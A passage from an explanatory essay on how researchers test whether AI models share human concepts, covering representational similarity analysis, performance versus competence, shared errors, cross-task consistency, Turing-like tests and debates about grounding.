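They got a similar result with recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. A network that relied entirely on a small patch added to each picture matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on the unaltered pictures did.

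These researchers planted the shortcuts deliberately, but argue that ordinary photographs can have the same effect. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane or a ship. A system that uses only shape and one that uses only texture may therefore arrange the four in nearly the same way.

In one of their examples, one system compares how objects reflect light and another compares the objects' shapes. The scores below, from 0 to 10, are invented to show how this could work.

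| Object | Shininess | Roundness |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 9 | 8 |
| Light bulb | 8 | 9 |
| Dog | 2 | 3 |
| Cat | 3 | 2 |
| Marble | 9 | 10 |
| Tennis ball | 1 | 10 |
| Knife | 9 | 1 |

For the balloon, light bulb, dog and cat, differences in shininess and differences in roundness have a correlation of 0.89. For the marble, tennis ball, knife and dog, the correlation is −0.49. The two systems are the same in both cases, but the shiny things in the first set are also round, while the second set includes a knife, which is shiny but not round.

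Conversely, two systems can do the same job but have different similarity structures. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four artificial neurons that respond to directions around a circle. If the neurons' preferred directions are right, up, left and down, the responses to any two of those directions have a similarity of 0. Turning every preferred direction by 45 degrees raises the similarity between responses to neighbouring directions to 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. A simple calculation can still recover the direction exactly from the responses in either version.

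*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a similar problem in trained networks. Two networks that both computed whether sums were odd or even looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features.

RSA can also miss differences that affect how well a network handles new cases. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed how a network's internal units were organised while it learned to recognise handwritten digits. Scores on RSA and two related measures barely changed, although the altered and unaltered networks differed in how well they handled unfamiliar inputs.

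These results concern internal activity, but a similarity structure built from odd-one-out choices is ambiguous in the same way. Naming the dimensions behind the choices helps resolve the ambiguity, as in the studies of everyday objects. A more direct check is to repeat the comparison on items where the suspected features no longer occur together.

### Failures that hide an ability

Disagreement with people can also be misleading. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that a system's performance can fall short of its competence for reasons unrelated to what it knows. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that unsupported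 things fall, and may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers tried teaching a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. This is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak is.

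Firestone recommends treating machines in the same way and describes three methods, one of which is to give the machine a human limitation. Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to mislead several image classifiers whose input first passed through a model of the human retina. To make the classifiers call a cat a dog, the alterations had to add features that also looked doglike to people. People who saw the altered picture briefly also called it a dog.

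Another method is to give people a machine's limitation, such as a fixed list of labels. But a short list can make agreement too easy, as the adversarial-image dispute showed.

The remaining method is to adapt the task separately to people and to networks. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a certain size. Neural networks' accuracy had seemed to decline gradually, but the experimenters had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches using the networks' own responses, the networks showed the same sharp drop.

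Firestone regards the need for different patches as a fairly minor difference between people and networks. It could matter more for a claim about shared concepts, because the patches show which parts of an object each relies on. A person and a network could both have sharp limits on what they can recognise and still use different features to identify an aeroplane.

Some differences remain after all these adjustments. Firestone describes tests in which nine image-recognition networks of the time performed at or near chance when judging whether two abstract shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The people and networks chose between the same two answers, and people's limited eyesight couldn't explain why they did better.

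Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction mostly in one direction. Researchers are quick to suspect that a model's success is superficial but tend to take its failures at face value. Millière and Rathkopf call the second mistake "auxiliary oversight" because it overlooks demands of the test that are unrelated to the ability being tested.

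For example, researchers can test whether a model prefers "Every child has studied" to "Every child have studied" by asking it which sentence is better or by checking which one it gives a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that models often did better on grammar when judged by their probabilities than by their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about a model that can't produce the answer format a test requires.

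Unequal preparation can also create an apparent difference between people and models. In one comparison, people handled sentences with deeply nested clauses better than language models did, but only the people had received training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

In the wolf example, suppose the model can't make out half of the ordinary photographs and has to guess on those. It would then agree with people on 70% of ordinary photographs if it had the concept and on 55% if it looked for snow. One disagreement would multiply the odds that it has the concept by 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67, instead of 0.25, so it would be much weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept.

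Failures can also look worse than they are if the human comparison is unrealistic. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against measuring machines by an inflated idea of human ability. Similarly, Firestone points out that a small child, despite having a human brain, would almost certainly score poorly on the behavioural part of Brain-Score, which rates how brain-like a model is.

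A researcher could blame any failure on some obstacle, so that explanation is convincing only if removing the obstacle improves the result, as it did when Lampinen added examples.

### Shared mistakes

When a picture clearly shows a cat, nearly every competent player says "cat", whatever they base the answer on, so a shared wrong answer can be more informative than a shared right one. Suppose a game has ten options, and most people who fail to recognise a blurred cat call it a dog. If a model with human-like concepts also misses the cat, it might say "dog" half the time. A model that fails for unrelated reasons might choose evenly among the nine wrong options and say "dog" 11% of the time. One shared "dog" would then multiply the odds that the model has human-like concepts by 0.5 / 0.11, or about 4.5.

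In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), the best models were more accurate than people on most of the unusual picture sets, but they still made mistakes on different pictures than people did. Models trained in very different ways made similar mistakes. Training on much more data often brought the models' mistakes closer to people's, which fits the later improvements in error consistency.

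People and a model can make the same mistake without sharing a concept. A blurred image of a cat may look more like a dog, so any system that detects outlines would mistake it for one. People also use shortcuts, and a model that uses the same ones will repeat their mistakes. Shared mistakes are therefore most useful as evidence when we know why people make them and the likely shortcuts don't predict them.

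### New cases

Having a concept includes being able to apply it to new cases. The network that relied on one pixel had perfect accuracy until the pixel disappeared. To reveal a shortcut like this, a new case has to change whatever the shortcut depends on, but it doesn't have to be strange. For example, more pictures of wolves in snow would not reveal that a model identifies wolves by the snow.

A new case may also demand a different skill. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person on this kind of analogy. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by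 analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version required counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly unless they could run code. People have to count too, but they can look back at the scrambled alphabet as they do.

A separate counting test could help show whether the model fails the analogies because it counts poorly. The researchers could ask it which letter comes two places after O in the scrambled alphabet, then examine only the analogies that need steps it can carry out. If the model still failed those, poor counting would no longer be a good explanation. It would be worth giving people the same test, since a few of them may also miscount.

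### Consistency across tasks

A player with a stable concept should draw similar distinctions when the question changes. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with the names of 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They estimated how similar the 30 items were to one another in three ways:

- People listed features of the items, and others checked which features applied to which items.
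- People decided which of two items was more similar to a third.
- People rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7.

The feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium, and the other answers came from workers on an American website many years later. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model a few years earlier, did versions of the same tasks. The table shows how much of the variation in one set of similarities was explained by the other.

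| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Feature lists and ratings | 84% | Less than 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | Less than 50% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that people use the same conceptual core for all three tasks, and that the language models may lack one. They also tested two models from Google's FLAN family on the choices and ratings, and found that these too were less coherent than people. Asking models to reason step by step brought their answers closer to people's but made only some more coherent.

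GPT-3 differed from people mainly in its ratings. Its feature lists and choices matched each other at 72%, no worse than the lowest figure for people. Its feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in people's feature lists, and its choices for 80% of the variation in people's choices, but its ratings for only 51% of the variation in people's ratings. GPT-3 may have been bad at using a seven-point scale, which would be a problem of performance. Having it rate the items on a different scale, or sort them into groups, would help show whether the concepts themselves were unstable.

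The human figures may also be high partly because the items were easy to divide into tools and animals. Of the 435 pairs, 225 combine a tool with an animal. In their choices and ratings, people mainly separated tools from animals and distinguished much less within each group. A player who could only tell tools from animals could therefore reproduce much of this structure. A harder test would be to repeat the analysis within the tools alone, with enough answers to measure the finer distinctions.

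No one seems to have directly repeated the three-task experiment with current models. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* collected 35,000 triplet judgments from each of 77 models, but it used only one kind of task, so it can't show whether a model's answers are consistent across tasks.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a more favourable result for Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from 2024. The model's internal representations predicted people's similarity judgments, categories and ratings of particular features. This shows that the model contained information useful for all three, but not that it would use that information consistently when answering questions, because the researchers extracted it themselves.

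For emotions, newer models may have the opposite problem. *Too Categorical to be Human* compared 72 people with eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 270 situations covering 15 emotions. A typical prompt described a situation and named the emotion, then asked, for example, how pleasant the situation was or how much effort it took.

The models arranged the emotions broadly as people did, but they rated cases of the same emotion as more similar, and cases of different emotions as less similar, than people did. Changing the wording or giving the models a demographic persona altered some ratings, but this pattern remained. The models were very consistent, more so than people. However, the experiment only changed the context of one rating task and did not compare ratings with feature lists or choices.

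*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes a more general measure of consistency. A model applies a concept while producing an answer, then answers related questions that test whether it applies the same concept when judging. A model could score high by consistently using a concept that people don't have, so evidence of a shared concept requires both consistency across tasks and agreement with people on each task.

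### Passing as human

A Turing test measures whether a judge can tell a machine from a person. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 such tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges (*Turing-like tests for language and vision*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026).

The language tasks were captioning pictures, associating words and holding conversations. The vision tasks were estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people would look. In most tests, the judge saw a single response or a fixed conversation and couldn't ask questions, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the tests "Turing-like".

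Human judges labelled AI captions as AI 46% of the time and AI conversations 47% of the time. To know whether they could tell AI responses from human ones, we also need to know how often they labelled human responses as AI. If they gave that label to 46% of human captions too, they couldn't tell the difference, but if they gave it to only 20%, they were often recognising the AI captions.

The AI judges did better than the human judges, although most were simple classifiers. In most of the tests, the AI judges had trained on labelled examples, while the human judges had no training. When Zhang and colleagues gave a classifier only as many examples as people saw in an experiment with feedback, people did better at judging colour estimates, but the classifier still did better on object detection and predictions of where people look. In a separate live test, judges could ask questions and always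 told GPT-3.5 Turbo from a person. They could not do this with Llama 3 70B after the team disabled its safeguards.

The AI systems ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3, so the strongest models of late 2026 might pass more often. But a system can pass as human without sharing human concepts. A program that stored thousands of people's word associations and returned one at random would look human on any word in its collection. But it would have no answer for a new word, and its answers to related words might be inconsistent.

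A system can also be easy to identify as an AI even if its concepts are similar to those of humans. A classifier may recognise a chatbot's captions by their length or punctuation. In the tangram game, a new prompt made GPT-5 much harder to recognise as an AI but barely improved its accuracy with human partners.

Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a system's ability to imitate people and its scores on conventional tests. Manner seems to be a large part of imitation. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) describes another experiment from that year in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a particular personality. Models were more convincing when they imitated ordinary people instead of polished assistants. An instruction about personality seems unlikely to give a model new concepts.

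A model may also pass more easily by giving typical answers. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026), a language model was closer to individual people than they were to one another on 22 of 25 morally or politically sensitive concepts. But on all 25, its answers varied less than people's. A model that always answered like the average person would produce roughly this pattern, and no single answer would reveal that it was a model.

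### What sharing a concept requires

Some philosophers and scientists hold that two systems share a concept if they behave alike across enough tasks, including new ones. This fits the behavioural definition of a concept, and it is how people judge each other's understanding in everyday life. A parent decides that a child understands "dog" from how the child uses the word, without examining the child's brain.

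Millière and Rathkopf defend a similar position. They argue that a model that learns a general method for adding numbers can be competent at addition even if people use a different method, and that denying this just because the method isn't human is "mechanistic chauvinism". If the definition of an ability included the biology behind it, no experiment could show that a computer had the ability.

However, they think evidence other than behaviour is useful too. A program that looks up memorised sums is incompetent at addition even if it gets every question on a test right. Looking inside the program can reveal this before anybody finds a sum it hasn't memorised.

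Others think that the right behaviour isn't enough, however varied it is. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. The answers are fluent, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. One reply is that the whole system of person, rulebook and room might understand Chinese, even though the person doesn't.

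The purpose of a comparison affects how much the mechanism matters. Grujicic (2023), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that RSA leaves open whether a network recognises objects by the mechanism the brain uses. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants the network to explain human vision, but less serious for someone who only wants a model to sort wolves from dogs as people do, provided it keeps doing so when conditions change.

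Another requirement is grounding, meaning that a concept must be connected to the things it is about. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, Dujmović and colleagues describe the philosopher Paul Churchland's argument from the 1990s that researchers could compare how two people represent an object by comparing patterns of activity in their brains. They object to treating the arrangement of such patterns as the representation itself. According to them, most psychologists and neuroscientists think a representation relates a mental state to something in the world. Two systems could have identical similarity structures and still attach them to different objects.

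Suresh and colleagues mention a related limitation of the text-only models they tested, which had never seen, touched or heard the things they were asked about. If having a concept requires such experience, multimodal models meet part of the requirement, since they can connect the word "hammer" to a photograph of a hammer. A stricter requirement might also include having held one. But people blind from birth can know a great deal about colours, so it isn't obvious which experiences are necessary for having a concept.

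Studies of grounding still rely on behaviour. *The Grounding Gap* compared the associations that people and 21 models produce for abstract concepts. The estimated correlation between groups of people was 0.96 or higher, and every model's correlation with people was far lower. The models may resemble one another partly because they learned from overlapping text. Since the gap between models and people is a difference in behaviour, somebody who thinks that only behaviour matters could accept it as evidence of different concepts.

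Many practical disagreements between these positions may therefore be testable, because a different mechanism or a lack of experience will often produce different answers somewhere, as it did when the researchers removed the pixel. The positions still conflict over two systems that would give the same answers in every possible case but work in entirely different ways, and no guessing or matching game could settle that dispute.
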